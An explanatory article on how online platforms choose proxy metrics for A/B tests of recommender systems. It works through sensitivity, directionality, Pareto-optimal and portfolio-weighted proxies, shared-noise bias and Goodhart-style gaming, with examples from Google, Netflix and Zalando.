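# Proxy Metrics in Engagement Optimisation: How Platforms Choose Them and How They Diverge from the Goal

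## How platforms test changes and why they need stand-in metrics

A proxy metric is a measurement that a company uses in place of an outcome it cares about more but cannot measure quickly or precisely enough. Online platforms such as YouTube, Netflix, Spotify and Facebook depend on proxy metrics because they want people to keep using the service for months and years, but have to decide within a week or two whether a product change helps. They count what people do straight away, such as clicking, liking and watching, and take a rise in those counts as a sign that the product has improved. This practice grew out of the way platforms run experiments, many of them on the recommender system.

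A recommender system chooses what each person sees. A streaming service holds far more songs or videos than a screen can show, so software first picks out some candidates, a machine-learning model then scores them for the user, and the app displays them in order of score. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube's model, which takes in the user's state and a list of candidate videos and returns a ranking. Engineers train it to maximise a reward built from recorded behaviour. They constantly change the model's structure, its training settings and the reward itself. Most of these changes are invisible on the screen, and nobody can tell whether a change is good just by looking at it.

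### How an A/B test works

Simply comparing people who use a feature with people who do not gives misleading answers. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments, gives the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where subscribers who see more error messages and crashes cancel less often. This happens because heavy users run into more crashes and also tend to stay, not because crashes keep customers.

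An A/B test avoids this problem by randomly assigning users to a control group, which keeps the current product, or a treatment group, which gets the changed one. Each user stays in the same group for the whole test. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference between them too large for chance to explain must come from the change.

The true effect is the change that the treatment causes in a metric. It can't be observed directly, so the test produces an estimated effect, which is the difference between the averages of the two groups. This estimate contains noise because the groups may differ by chance. For example, one may include a few more people who were already about to cancel. The standard error measures the typical size of this noise. It is the spread of the estimates the company would get if it repeated the test many times with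 new random groups. With n users in each group, the standard error equals √(2σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of the metric across users, so a company needs four times as many users to halve it.

Analysts divide the estimated effect by its standard error and call the result statistically significant if the ratio passes a fixed threshold. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, give 5% as the usual error rate, so a change with no effect would pass the threshold in one test out of twenty. The threshold is 1.645 for a one-sided test, which detects only improvement, and 1.96 in either direction for a two-sided test, which also detects harm. A statistically significant effect is not necessarily large or important.

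Power is the probability that a test gives a statistically significant result when the change has a true effect of a given size. Most teams want at least 80%, according to Spotify's *What is a False Negative Rate (Type II Error)?*. At 80% power, tests still miss an average of one in five real improvements of that size.

### From idea to launch

Zito and colleagues write that a team of engineers, data scientists and product managers at a large technology company starts with an idea, builds it and tests it on a small share of traffic for one or two weeks. If the metrics look promising, the team takes the result to a launch review to decide whether all users get the change.

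Before an A/B test, recommender teams usually train the new model and score it offline on recorded data. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this process at DASHEN, a gaming-community app run by the Chinese company NetEase, where AI agents now do the research, write the code, train the models and evaluate them offline. Engineers still choose which candidates go into an A/B test, and people still decide at the launch review. The logs contain 1,586 completed offline evaluations over several months, and nine launch reviews recorded gains with real users. Wang and colleagues report that agents at YouTube run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers worked by hand.

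Platforms ran many experiments even before agents arrived. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, estimates that a platform with over ten million monthly users runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. Companies run so many because most ideas fail. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, and that the share is more like 10 to 20% in heavily optimised products like Bing and Google. A team that has to test five or ten ideas to find one that works cannot wait a year for each result.

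### The metrics in one example

Suppose a music streaming service wants to test a new recommendation model. The company wants subscribers to stay, so its north star metric (the long-term outcome it says it wants to improve) is retention, the share of subscribers who still subscribe after, say, 90 days.

The service also records clicks, likes, skips and minutes played. Each of these is an auxiliary metric, a single measured behaviour. If the team judges the new model by likes, or by a weighted mix of likes and clicks, that quantity is its proxy metric. Teams can use past experiments to find good weights. Schultzberg writes in *When Proxy Metrics Break* that long-term retention is often the business goal at Spotify, and that likes are a plausible proxy for it because someone who likes a song probably means to come back and hear it again.

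Guardrail metrics are those the new model must not worsen, even if it increases likes. Common choices are crash rates, start-up time and calls to customer support. The more serious mistake with a proxy is seeing a gain that isn't there, but with a guardrail it is missing real harm, so each extra guardrail raises the number of users a test needs. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* reports that the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrails detect a regression. That figure includes experiments whose main metric showed no improvement, so it overstates how often a guardrail alone stopped a launch.

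### Retention barely moves

The streaming service could in principle skip the likes and test the new model on retention. The trouble is the number of users this takes. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, sets out the standard formula for the sample that a test needs in each group to reach 80% power:

n = (z + 0.84)² · 2σ² / τ²

Here τ is the true effect, σ² the variance of the metric between users, and z the significance threshold. The estimates from repeated tests would form a bell curve around τ, with 80% of them above the point 0.84 standard errors below τ. For 80% of tests to clear the threshold, τ must therefore equal (z + 0.84) standard errors. Writing the standard error as √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

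Now suppose retention is 95% and the new model truly raises it to 95.05%. Retention is a yes-or-no outcome for each user, so its variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. With z = 1.645, the calculation is 2.485² × 2 × 0.0475 / 0.0005², or about 2.3 million users in each group. A two-sided test would need about 3 million. If the true gain were half as large, the original test would need four times as many users, about 9.4 million. The gain is worth having, because with 100 million subscribers it means keeping 50,000 people who would otherwise have left. But a test with 100,000 users in each group would have a standard error of roughly 0.1 percentage points, twice the size of the gain, and a power of only about 13%.

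If 30% of listeners like at least one song in their first week and the same model raises this to 30.5%, the formula gives about 104,000 users in each group for a test on likes. This test needs fewer users only because the effect is larger, since likes vary more between users than retention does in this example (a variance of 0.21 against 0.0475).

Real tests show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues list seven changes that AI agents found for one major part of YouTube. Four had a significant effect on the site-wide metric, but each moved it by only 0.05% or 0.06%. Six of the seven significantly moved a narrower metric for that part of the site alone. On the site-wide metric, the agents' changes did better on average than 64% of the conventional launches of the previous six months, so most ordinary launches presumably move it even less. Chou looked at 50 treatment groups from 15 Netflix tests,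 in a programme that used plays as its north star metric and clicks as a proxy. Clicks showed a significant effect in about 60% of the groups and plays in about 25%, even though a typical test had about five million users per group. Jeunen (2024) writes in *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* that teams that insist on the north star metric have to run long tests, which still often miss real improvements.

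### Effects change after the test ends

Even with more users, a company cannot measure outcomes that have not happened yet. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives the example of a streaming service that tests how a recommendation algorithm affects 90-day retention, with new users joining over twelve weeks. At a review in the fourth month, the service has retention data for about a third of these users but first-week engagement data for all of them.

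Effects also grow and shrink with time. A new feature draws attention partly because it is new, and this novelty effect fades. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest experiment with badging, the small markers that signal something new in an app, which raised daily active users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. User learning is slower and can instead make an effect grow, as people find out over weeks whether the recommendations or advertisements are worth their attention. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The recommender can change during this time too, because it trains on the behaviour its own recommendations produce.

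Retention responds especially slowly. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe said that a ranking change on social media can take around a month to show half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the retention gain in the streaming example built up at that pace, along an exponential curve, a two-week test would show a little under 30% of it. Detecting an effect that small would take nearly twelve times as many users as detecting the full one, or about 27 million per group instead of 2.3 million.

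The effect of a change varies in size over time much more often than it reverses direction. Most participants did not think that short-run gains often turn into long-run losses, and the exceptions they named were mainly changes to content quality signals, aggressive monetisation in games, and pricing. They also cited an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, but two months is short for a company that cares about effects over years, and the participants noted that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop.

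### Goodhart's law

People who distrust proxy metrics usually appeal to Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist at the Bank of England who was writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, which says that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities in which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cites an essay by Keith Hoskin. Goodhart has called the law "a throwaway line in a speech", in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns genuine regularities, not coincidences,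 and that these regularities depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Likes may really have predicted retention while listeners gave them unprompted, but may stop predicting it once a team makes the like button pulse. There are several kinds of such failure, with different causes.

### Two gaps

Two different things can go wrong between a rise in likes and a better service, and discussions of engagement often run them together.

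One is a gap between the proxy metric and the north star metric, as when likes go up but retention does not. Schultzberg describes seeing teams raise a proxy by 20% with changes aimed directly at it, while the north star metric later turned out to have barely moved. A company can check for this by keeping a holdback, a group of users who stay on the old version after launch, and comparing their retention with that of other users some months later. It has a commercial reason to check, since it loses money if subscribers leave.

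The other gap is between the north star metric and user value, meaning what is good for users or what they would endorse on reflection. Someone may keep a subscription because they forgot to cancel it, or open an app every evening and wish they did not. A longer or larger test does not help, because it only measures retention more accurately. The company needs other evidence, such as what users say when asked.

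The usual definitions hide this gap. Spotify's *What is a North Star Metric?* defines a north star metric as the one that best captures the value a product delivers to its users, and calls daily active users a poor choice because it only "counts who shows up". Yet its examples include time spent listening and weekly hours of content consumed, which also record activity. Sigerson and colleagues treat predicting daily active users six months ahead as the standard problem, and they describe the outcomes that platforms prioritise as business outcomes. Wang and colleagues name long-term user satisfaction as the ultimate goal of YouTube's system but judge their results by "north star business metrics", which can improve without users becoming more satisfied. For example, if the streaming service made its cancellation page harder to find, retention could rise, and still be higher a year later, without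 the service being any better for the people who stayed.

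## How a proxy metric is chosen from past experiments

A company that runs thousands of A/B tests a year builds up a record of each test's estimated effects on likes, clicks, viewing time and often dozens of other auxiliary metrics. If a test ran long enough, the record also includes its effect on the north star metric. A team that needs a proxy metric can search this record for a metric on which the tests' early effects agreed with their later effects on the north star metric. The team compares product changes rather than people because it needs to know whether the changes that raised likes also raised retention. A comparison of people could mislead the team, since listeners who like many songs may keep their subscriptions longer simply because they care more about music.

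### Sensitivity and directionality

Sensitivity is how often a metric shows a statistically significant effect across a set of experiments. Zito and colleagues, who built proxy metrics for a large recommender system at Google, calculate it from the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. For J past tests,

sensitivity = (number of tests in which |t| exceeds the threshold) / J

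If a music service has run 300 tests, and likes moved significantly in 90 of them and retention in 18, then the sensitivity of likes is 30% and the sensitivity of retention is 6%. Most of the 18 retention results may be false positives, because at the usual 5% error rate, about 15 would be expected even if none of the 300 changes had affected retention.

With only a few past tests, this share changes in large steps. In that case, Zito and colleagues suggest average sensitivity, the mean of |t| over all tests. It changes smoothly but can depend heavily on one test with a very large effect.

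A metric can be insensitive because its estimates are noisy or because product changes rarely affect it. Microsoft's *Beyond Power Analysis* shows why a team should check both, using Time in App, a metric from the workplace chat product Microsoft Teams. A week of full traffic was enough to detect a change of 0.3%, which the team thought new features could plausibly produce. But in past tests where the team had good evidence of a real effect, for example on chats or calls, Time in App had failed to detect nearly all of the effects. The team then capped extreme values and used the logarithm of Time in App instead, so that a few very heavy users no longer dominated the average. A sample-size formula could not have revealed the problem, because it assumes the size of the true effect.

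Directionality is how well effects on a metric agree with long-term effects on the north star metric. Zito and colleagues mostly measure it with a correlation. If xⱼ is the early effect on the metric in test j, and yⱼ the later effect on the north star metric,

directionality = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² · Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all tests. The result is 1 if the two effects always rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Both effects are estimates from the same users, so shared noise can push the correlation above its true value.

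Some companies check directionality against tests whose correct result they already know, either because they made the product worse on purpose or because analysts labelled the results by hand. Jeunen describes a collection of 153 tests from the Indian video apps ShareChat and Moj, 58 of which had a known winner. Checking against known results is slow, whereas the correlation needs no labels and works for any test that ran long enough.

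Google's tests lasted only 30 days, however, and Google counted the average effect on daily active users over the last seven as the long-term effect. If such effects built up as slowly as those of ranking changes on social media can, the last week would show a little under half of the eventual effect. Correlations with a proxy would stay the same if every effect grew in the same proportion, because correlation doesn't depend on scale, but they would be less reliable if changes that help slowly looked no better after a month than changes that never help.

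### Why a team can't simply take the most sensitive metric

Zito and colleagues plotted sensitivity against directionality for 70 auxiliary metrics across more than 300 experiments. Metrics that moved often (high sensitivity) tended to correlate weakly with the long-term north star metric (low directionality). The early effect on daily active users had the lowest sensitivity and the highest correlation. Chou also treats this trade-off as typical.

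A likely reason is that sensitive metrics measure behaviour that a change affects directly. A new home page layout can easily shift clicks on the home page, but some of those clicks may replace clicks elsewhere in the app, and most don't affect whether someone returns next month. The number of daily active users depends on everything that brings people back, and any single change is a small part of that.

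Jeunen shows that choosing a metric for sensitivity alone can favour one that gets the direction of an effect wrong. Earlier work on web search had chosen weights for a combined metric by maximising its average z-score, the same ratio of effect to standard error as the t-statistic, over past tests with a known winner. In two tests where the new version really was better, a metric with z-scores of −2.58 and 8.00 averages 2.71, while one that scores 1.97 in both averages 1.97. Maximising the average would select the first metric, even though it would have led the team to reject one of the two improvements with confidence.

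In the real tests, the weights that maximised the average z-score also produced metrics that significantly contradicted the north star metric in some experiments. Jeunen eliminated these contradictions by minimising p-values instead. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the change had no effect. It hardly falls when a z-score goes from 4 to 8, but it rises steeply when the result points the wrong way, so one very strong success can't make up for a serious error. With a version of this objective that penalises results in the wrong direction even more heavily, the average z-score at ShareChat fell from 7.55 to 4.33, while the median rose from 2.67 to 3.17.

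### Pareto optimal proxies

Zito and colleagues search for the best available compromises between sensitivity and directionality. Their proxy metric is a weighted sum of auxiliary metrics:

proxy effect = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w_M X_M

Each X is the estimated percentage effect on one of M auxiliary metrics. The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, so the team can read each one as the importance of its metric. The team reverses the sign of any metric that tracks behaviour suggesting a bad experience, such as abandoning a page. Every choice of weights gives a different proxy, and the team can calculate each proxy's sensitivity and directionality from the same past tests.

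One proxy dominates another if it is at least as good on both sensitivity and directionality and better on at least one. For example, a proxy with a sensitivity of 20% and a correlation of 0.7 dominates one with 18% and 0.6, so the team can discard the second. It does not dominate a proxy with 30% and 0.5, because that one is more sensitive. The proxies that no other proxy dominates form the Pareto front. On the front, a team can gain sensitivity only by giving up directionality.

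No formula gives the front directly. Sensitivity is the number of tests that pass a threshold, so it jumps as the weights change, and the usual gradient-based methods don't work. The simplest algorithm draws weights at random and calculates both measures for the resulting proxy. It keeps the new proxy unless an earlier one dominates it, discards any earlier ones that the new one dominates, and repeats. Zito and colleagues ran 4,000 draws per auxiliary metric, or 60,000 for 15 metrics. Most draws land far from the front, and this gets worse as the number of metrics grows.

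Their other algorithm divides the range of sensitivity into 14 bins. Within each bin, a standard optimisation routine repeatedly subdivides the space of possible weights to look for those with the highest correlation. With five auxiliary metrics, the two algorithms found practically the same front. With 15, the binned search took longer but found better proxies at the two ends, where sensitivity or correlation is very high.

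A person then has to pick one proxy from the front, because the past tests can show how much directionality is lost for a given gain in sensitivity, but not whether the company should accept that loss. Zito and colleagues choose the final weights based on statistical properties and product considerations, and they suggest keeping about ten candidates and watching how they move together for a while. Most of the weight falls on early daily active users towards the directional end of the front, and shifts to metrics that cover one part of the product towards the sensitive end.

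People also decide which auxiliary metrics go into the search. For changes to the home feed, a useful metric at Google was whether the user had a satisfactory watch from the home page. Engineers there were already using many of the best metrics informally. Jeunen cut about 100 metrics down to 10, because 153 tests are too few to fit 100 weights and because colleagues find a short formula easier to trust. Ratios did badly because they can fall even when a change increases both quantities. If plays rise by 10% and likes by 5%, for example, likes per play fall by about 4.5%. Raw totals also did badly, because a few heavy users generate most of the activity. Counting the days on which each user played at least a certain number of videos worked better.

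### How the proxy did on later experiments

Zito and colleagues fitted their proxy on the 300 experiments, then applied it to more than 500 related ones from the following six months. The proxy was significant 8.5 times as often as the early effect on daily active users. They publish only this ratio, but because the proxy's rate of significance cannot exceed 100%, the early effect was significant in at most 12% of tests.

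The proxy was significant in 72% of the tests that had a significant long-term effect on daily active users, compared with about 40% for early daily active users. In these tests, the proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term effect. Zito and colleagues did see such reversals in other analyses, but in less than 1% of experiments.

That last figure depends on the denominator. In the same paper's simulated set of 1,000 experiments, the proxy and the north star metric move significantly in opposite directions in three. That is 0.3% of all the experiments, but 2.7% of the 113 in which both metrics are significant, the only ones where a reversal could be noticed. The absence of reversals in the 500 real tests is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the long-term effect was significant in 50 of them, the proxy was significant in about 36 of those, and finding no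 reversals in 36 tests is compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 8%.

Zito and colleagues summarise a proxy's record in a proxy score:

proxy score = (detections − mistakes) / (number of tests in which the north star metric is significant)

A detection is an experiment in which both metrics move significantly in the same direction, and a mistake is one in which they move significantly in opposite directions. The simulated set has 110 detections and three mistakes, and the north star metric is significant in 133 experiments, so the score is (110 − 3)/133, or 0.80. The score leaves out the 296 experiments in which only the proxy is significant. These make up nearly three quarters of the proxy's significant results, and they are the cases a company wants a proxy for.

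In the real data, Zito and colleagues grouped the tests with no significant long-term effect by whether the proxy was negative, neutral or positive. Launching the changes with a positive proxy would have increased daily active users on average. That average can still include harmful launches, and holdbacks at Google later revealed some with small negative effects.

Other evidence suggests that a combined metric adds less. Jeunen found that the learned metric alone was not significantly better than the best single auxiliary metric. Testing it alongside the north star metric and the best existing proxies was much more useful, cutting the number of users needed by up to a factor of eight compared with the north star metric alone. Experts at a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that the early effect on the north star metric is often hard to beat as a guide to its long-term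 effect. However, they mostly judged a metric by whether it would lead to the same decision as the long-term result, and if most early and late results are inconclusive, the decisions will usually agree anyway. Google's comparison counted how many significant long-term effects each metric detected, and early results for daily active users missed more than half.

### Proxy quality

The Pareto method doesn't settle how much sensitivity is worth. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two properties into one number. In a new test, the team sees only the estimated effect on the proxy, but it cares about the true effect on the north star metric. Proxy quality is the correlation between these two quantities across experiments:

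corr(true north star effect, estimated proxy effect) = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics. The signal is the variance of the true proxy effects across experiments, and the noise is the squared standard error of the proxy effect within the test.

The formula follows from writing the estimated effect as the true effect plus a random error. The error is unrelated to the true effect on the north star metric, so it doesn't change the covariance between that effect and the estimate. But it raises the variance of the estimate from the signal to the signal plus the noise. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the error divides ρ by √(1 + noise/signal).

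Noise is inversely proportional to the number of users in the test, while ρ and the signal stay the same, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. For example, suppose that in a small test metric A has ρ = 0.9 and a noise/signal ratio of 15, while metric B has ρ = 0.5 and a ratio of 1. B is the better proxy in that test. With 15 times as many users, the ratios fall to 1 and 1/15, and A becomes the better proxy.

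| Metric and test | Noise/signal | Proxy quality | Tests with a significant result | Tests with the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small test | 15 | 0.23 | 6% | 57% |
| B, small test | 1 | 0.35 | 17% | 62% |
| A, large test | 1 | 0.64 | 17% | 72% |
| B, large test | 1/15 | 0.48 | 62% | 66% |

B is the better proxy in the small test, where the estimates of A are almost pure noise. A becomes better once the sample is a little more than five times as large. In the large test, B is statistically significant far more often than A, but it often measures something unrelated to the north star metric, so adding users cannot raise B's quality above 0.5.

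The last two columns assume that true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the estimated proxy effect and the true north star effect have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(quality)/π. The proxy with the highest quality therefore also gives the wrong sign least often. The percentages look worse than Google's record of no reversals because they include every test, even those with tiny effects and no significant result.

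### Proxies as a portfolio

The same idea extends to a weighted sum of metrics. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that choosing the weights is then mathematically the same as a standard finance problem, in which an investor divides money among assets to maximise expected return relative to risk (the Sharpe ratio). An auxiliary metric's "return" is the covariance of its true effects with those on the north star metric, and the "risk" is the variance of the combined estimate, including noise. Two auxiliary metrics that carry nearly the same information won't both get large weights, just as an investor gains little from holding two shares that always move together. The finance problem has a well-known efficient solution, so this method needs no random search.

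In the example, suppose the true effects on A and B have equal variance and a correlation of 0.45, and their noise is independent. The best mix for the small test gives A 17% of the weight and B 83%, and has a quality of 0.40. For the large test, the weight on A rises to 55% and the quality to 0.70. Both mixes are better than either metric alone. Chou shows mathematically that the best mix depends on test size in a similar way when it includes the north star metric.

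A company using the method has to estimate ρ and the signal because it can't observe either. Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a statistical model to past tests to separate the variation in true effects from the noise. They found that, for a given metric, noise fell with sample size in nearly the same way across all their experiments. A team can therefore calculate the weights from the planned number of users alone before a test starts, which prevents anyone from picking a flattering metric after seeing the results.

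The researchers tried this on 307 A/B tests of a recommender system, with samples of about a million to about a hundred million users. Experts had picked three auxiliary metrics they thought relevant to long-term satisfaction. The researchers repeatedly fitted the weights on three quarters of the tests and scored them on the rest. For comparison, they fitted a baseline mix with fixed weights that maximise the proxy score.

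| Metric | Proxy quality | Proxy score | Tests with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix that adapts to test size | 0.30 | 0.67 | 18% |
| Baseline mix with fixed weights | 0.28 | 0.61 | 18% |
| Auxiliary metric 1 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 6% |
| Auxiliary metric 2 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 37% |
| Auxiliary metric 3 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 17% |

The adaptive mix had the highest proxy score, although the method does not optimise for that score. Its lead over the fixed mix is small, amounting to fewer than two tests if the north star metric was significant in 30 of the 307. The differences between the single metrics are larger. Metric 2 was twice as sensitive as either mix, but its proxy score was only a third as high. Metric 3 seemed reasonable to the experts but was almost useless. Under the bell-curve assumption, a proxy with the best quality in the table, 0.30, has the right sign in about 60% of tests.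 Such a proxy can improve the average result of many decisions, but it is weak evidence about any single change with a small estimated effect.

### When new experiments differ from old ones

Both methods assume that the true effects in each experiment, past or future, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so that a correlation in the old tests also holds in the new ones. Zito and colleagues think this is reasonable at companies where most tests are minor adjustments to a recommendation algorithm, and Google refits its proxy every five or six months in case the distribution shifts. Tripuraneni and colleagues call the assumption strong. They found no significant evidence against it in their own data, but warn that the method may fail where conditions change quickly.

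The assumption is easiest to defend within one kind of experiment. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that a formula learned from notification tests could be very misleading for ranking tests, and that even a formula for notifications goes out of date as teams try new kinds of notification. The long tests aren't a random sample either. Teams usually stop a test early when a change has a very large effect, especially a bad one, so the data contain few examples of a proxy predicting serious harm.

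A proxy can also fail once teams know that it decides their launches, because they can then design changes to move it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company whose past tests show that engagement at seven days correlates with engagement at 60 days. A team that learns this could send every user a notification on the seventh day. Engagement at seven days would rise, but for a reason that was rare in the old tests, so the old correlation would be no reason to expect a rise at 60 days. The pulsing like button that Schultzberg warns against is a similar change.

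The proxy quality formula shows how such a shift can go unnoticed. Suppose metric B is likes and the company runs only small tests. While every test changes the recommendations, ρ is 0.5, proxy quality is 0.35, and likes are significant in 17% of tests. Then the teams learn that the company decides launches by likes, and half of their new tests change the like button. These tests typically move likes twice as much as changes to the recommendations do, and they have no effect on retention. Across the new mixture of tests, ρ drops to 0.22 and quality to 0.19, even though the noise/signal ratio improves from 1 to 0.4. Likes are now significant in 27% of tests, so the metric looks better if judged by sensitivity alone. The company would see that increase within weeks, but it could discover the fall in ρ only after enough of the new tests had run long enough to measure retention.

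## When a correlation with the long-term goal can be trusted

The correlation a team uses to choose its proxy can mislead for two reasons. Noise shared by the proxy and retention estimates can inflate it. Even without that noise, it only describes past changes on average, so it may not hold for a new change that affects retention in a way the proxy doesn't capture.

### Three correlations

Likes and retention at a music service can be correlated across users, across estimated effects or across true effects.

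The service can measure the correlation across users without running a test, but much of it may reflect differences in how much people care about music.

The correlation across estimated effects is calculated over past A/B tests, between each test's estimated effect on the proxy and its estimated effect on the long-term goal. The directionality that Google's researchers calculated for their Pareto method is a correlation of this kind.

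The correlation across true effects is the ρ in the proxy quality formula. Only this correlation means that changes that raise likes tend to raise retention.

The correlation across estimated effects mixes the other two. Random assignment sometimes puts a few more devoted listeners in the treatment group. They like more songs and also stay longer, so both estimated effects come out too high. In another test they end up in the control group, and both estimates come out too low. With n users in each group,

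covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + 2 × (covariance across users) / n

The last term is the shared noise. Sigerson and colleagues describe how to see it by randomly reassigning the users of past tests to placebo treatment and control groups. The true effects are then zero, but the estimated effects on two metrics can still be strongly correlated. According to the formula, their correlation across many of these placebo tests equals the metrics' correlation across users. Adding more tests doesn't remove the shared noise, but adding users to each test reduces it.

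Shared noise may also partly explain why Google found that the early effect on daily active users correlated most strongly with the long-term effect. A group that happens to contain more devoted users will have more active users both early and late.

### Clickbait

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, use clickbait to show how shared noise can make a bad proxy look good. People who click a lot also tend to stay subscribed, so clicks and retention are correlated across users. But making titles more sensational can raise clicks without persuading anyone to stay.

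The researchers, most of whom work at Netflix, judge a proxy by how much the company would gain in its north star metric if it launched every change with a positive estimated effect on the proxy. If true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average gain per test is proportional to

(covariance of true effects) / (standard deviation of estimated proxy effects)

A team might try to measure this gain by adding up the estimated north star effects of the changes it would have launched. That naive estimate is instead proportional to

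(covariance of true effects + 2 × covariance across users / n) / (standard deviation of estimated proxy effects)

In the paper's simulation, true effects have a standard deviation of 0.01 on the proxy and 0.0001 on the north star metric, with a correlation of 0.8, so their covariance is 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.0001, or 8 × 10⁻⁷. Across users, the two metrics have standard deviations of 10 and 0.10 and a correlation of 0.4. With a million users in each group, shared noise adds a covariance of 2 × 0.4 × 10 × 0.10 / 1,000,000, also 8 × 10⁻⁷, so the naive estimate is twice the true gain.

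An error of this size matters more when it differs between candidates. Suppose the team also considers a clickbait metric with the same standard deviations and a correlation of 0.9 across users but only 0.1 across true effects. The table shows the correlations the team would find across many tests.

| Metric | Across users | Across estimated effects, 1 million users per group | Across estimated effects, 10 million users per group | Across true effects |
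|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good proxy | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Clickbait metric | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

With a million users per group, the team would choose the clickbait metric, because the good proxy looks better only above about 1.4 million. Noise also makes the good proxy look worse than it is. Random error lowers its correlation from 0.80 to 0.53, even though the shared part of the error doubles its covariance.

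The distortion also appears in real tests. In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) took 96 comparisons from Netflix tests and plotted the estimated effects on a long-term metric against those on a short-term one, first with 15 million users from each test and then with one million. The treatments were the same, but the fitted line was about 50% steeper with one million users. A team using that line would expect about 50% more long-term gain from the same short-term gain than with the line from the larger samples.

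### Removing the shared noise

The most direct remedy is to subtract the noise. A company has data on millions of users, so it can easily estimate the covariance across them with precision. In the simulation above, subtracting 8 × 10⁻⁷ from the observed covariance leaves the true value. The same correction works for the variances. The method assumes that users vary in about the same way in every test, which Bibaut and colleagues consider often reasonable. At Netflix, subtraction reduced the typical error in the covariance by about 63%.

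If users vary differently from test to test, the team can use a jackknife, which pairs each user's data with the average effect calculated from all the other users in the same test. One user's random variation then never appears on both sides of a multiplication, so the two sides share only the effect of the treatment. However, the company has to process data from every user in every test.

Sample splitting is a simpler way to apply the same idea. The team randomly splits each test's users in half, then estimates the effect on likes from one half and the effect on retention from the other. Both halves received the same treatment, but a surplus of devoted listeners in one does not make a surplus in the other more likely. Chou and colleagues use one part of the users to make launch decisions and the rest to measure the gain, a method Netflix has used to compare launch rules.

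Splitting the samples in half increases the ordinary noise in each estimate. In the example with a million users per group, the correlation between the halves would be 0.16 for the good proxy and 0.02 for the clickbait metric. The order is now right, but both correlations are small, and a correlation estimated from 100 tests has a standard error of about 0.10. A team with few tests could still easily pick the wrong metric.

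### When the correction makes the choice worse

Because of this uncertainty, it can be better to leave the shared noise in. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) examines 262 tests and 69 candidate proxies at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, and finds that removing the noise can make the ranking of the candidates less accurate.

In the paper's example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star metric, and shared noise adds another 1.0. For proxy B, the figures are 0.8 and 0.4. Without a correction, the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2 on average, so A leads by 0.8. An exact correction recovers the true values, which reduces A's lead to 0.2 but leaves the uncertainty from the limited number of tests unchanged. To rank A first as reliably as before, the team would need a standard error a quarter as large, which requires sixteen times as many tests.

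This happens only if the metrics most closely related to the north star metric across users also tend to be the best proxies. Provenzano checked this at Zalando by splitting each test's customers into two halves. Ranking the candidate metrics by shared noise gave an order similar to ranking them by agreement between the halves, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

In simulations based on the Zalando data, the uncorrected method ranked two candidates correctly 82% of the time. Subtracting the shared noise from the covariance lowered this to 73%, and also rescaling the result into a correlation lowered it to 64%. Adjusting only for the noise in the proxy's own variance did best, at 85%. When Provenzano removed the shared noise from the simulation, the uncorrected method was right only 60% of the time, and nearly all the corrections beat it.

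The result may not hold at other companies. Only about a tenth of the variation in Zalando's estimated north star effects came from true effects, and the rest was noise. On real tests held out from the ranking, the methods came out in nearly the order the simulation predicted, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clickbait example shows the opposite pattern, because the metric most closely related to retention across users is the worst proxy. A company can check which pattern it has by splitting its own tests. A team that wants to know how much retention to expect from a rise in likes needs the correction either way, because an estimate that ranks the proxies correctly can still be double the true value.

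### What a surrogate must satisfy

Even if a team knew the true correlation, it could not be sure how a single new change would affect the north star metric. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a change truly raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If effects follow a bell curve, there is still about a 9% chance that the change lowers the north star metric.

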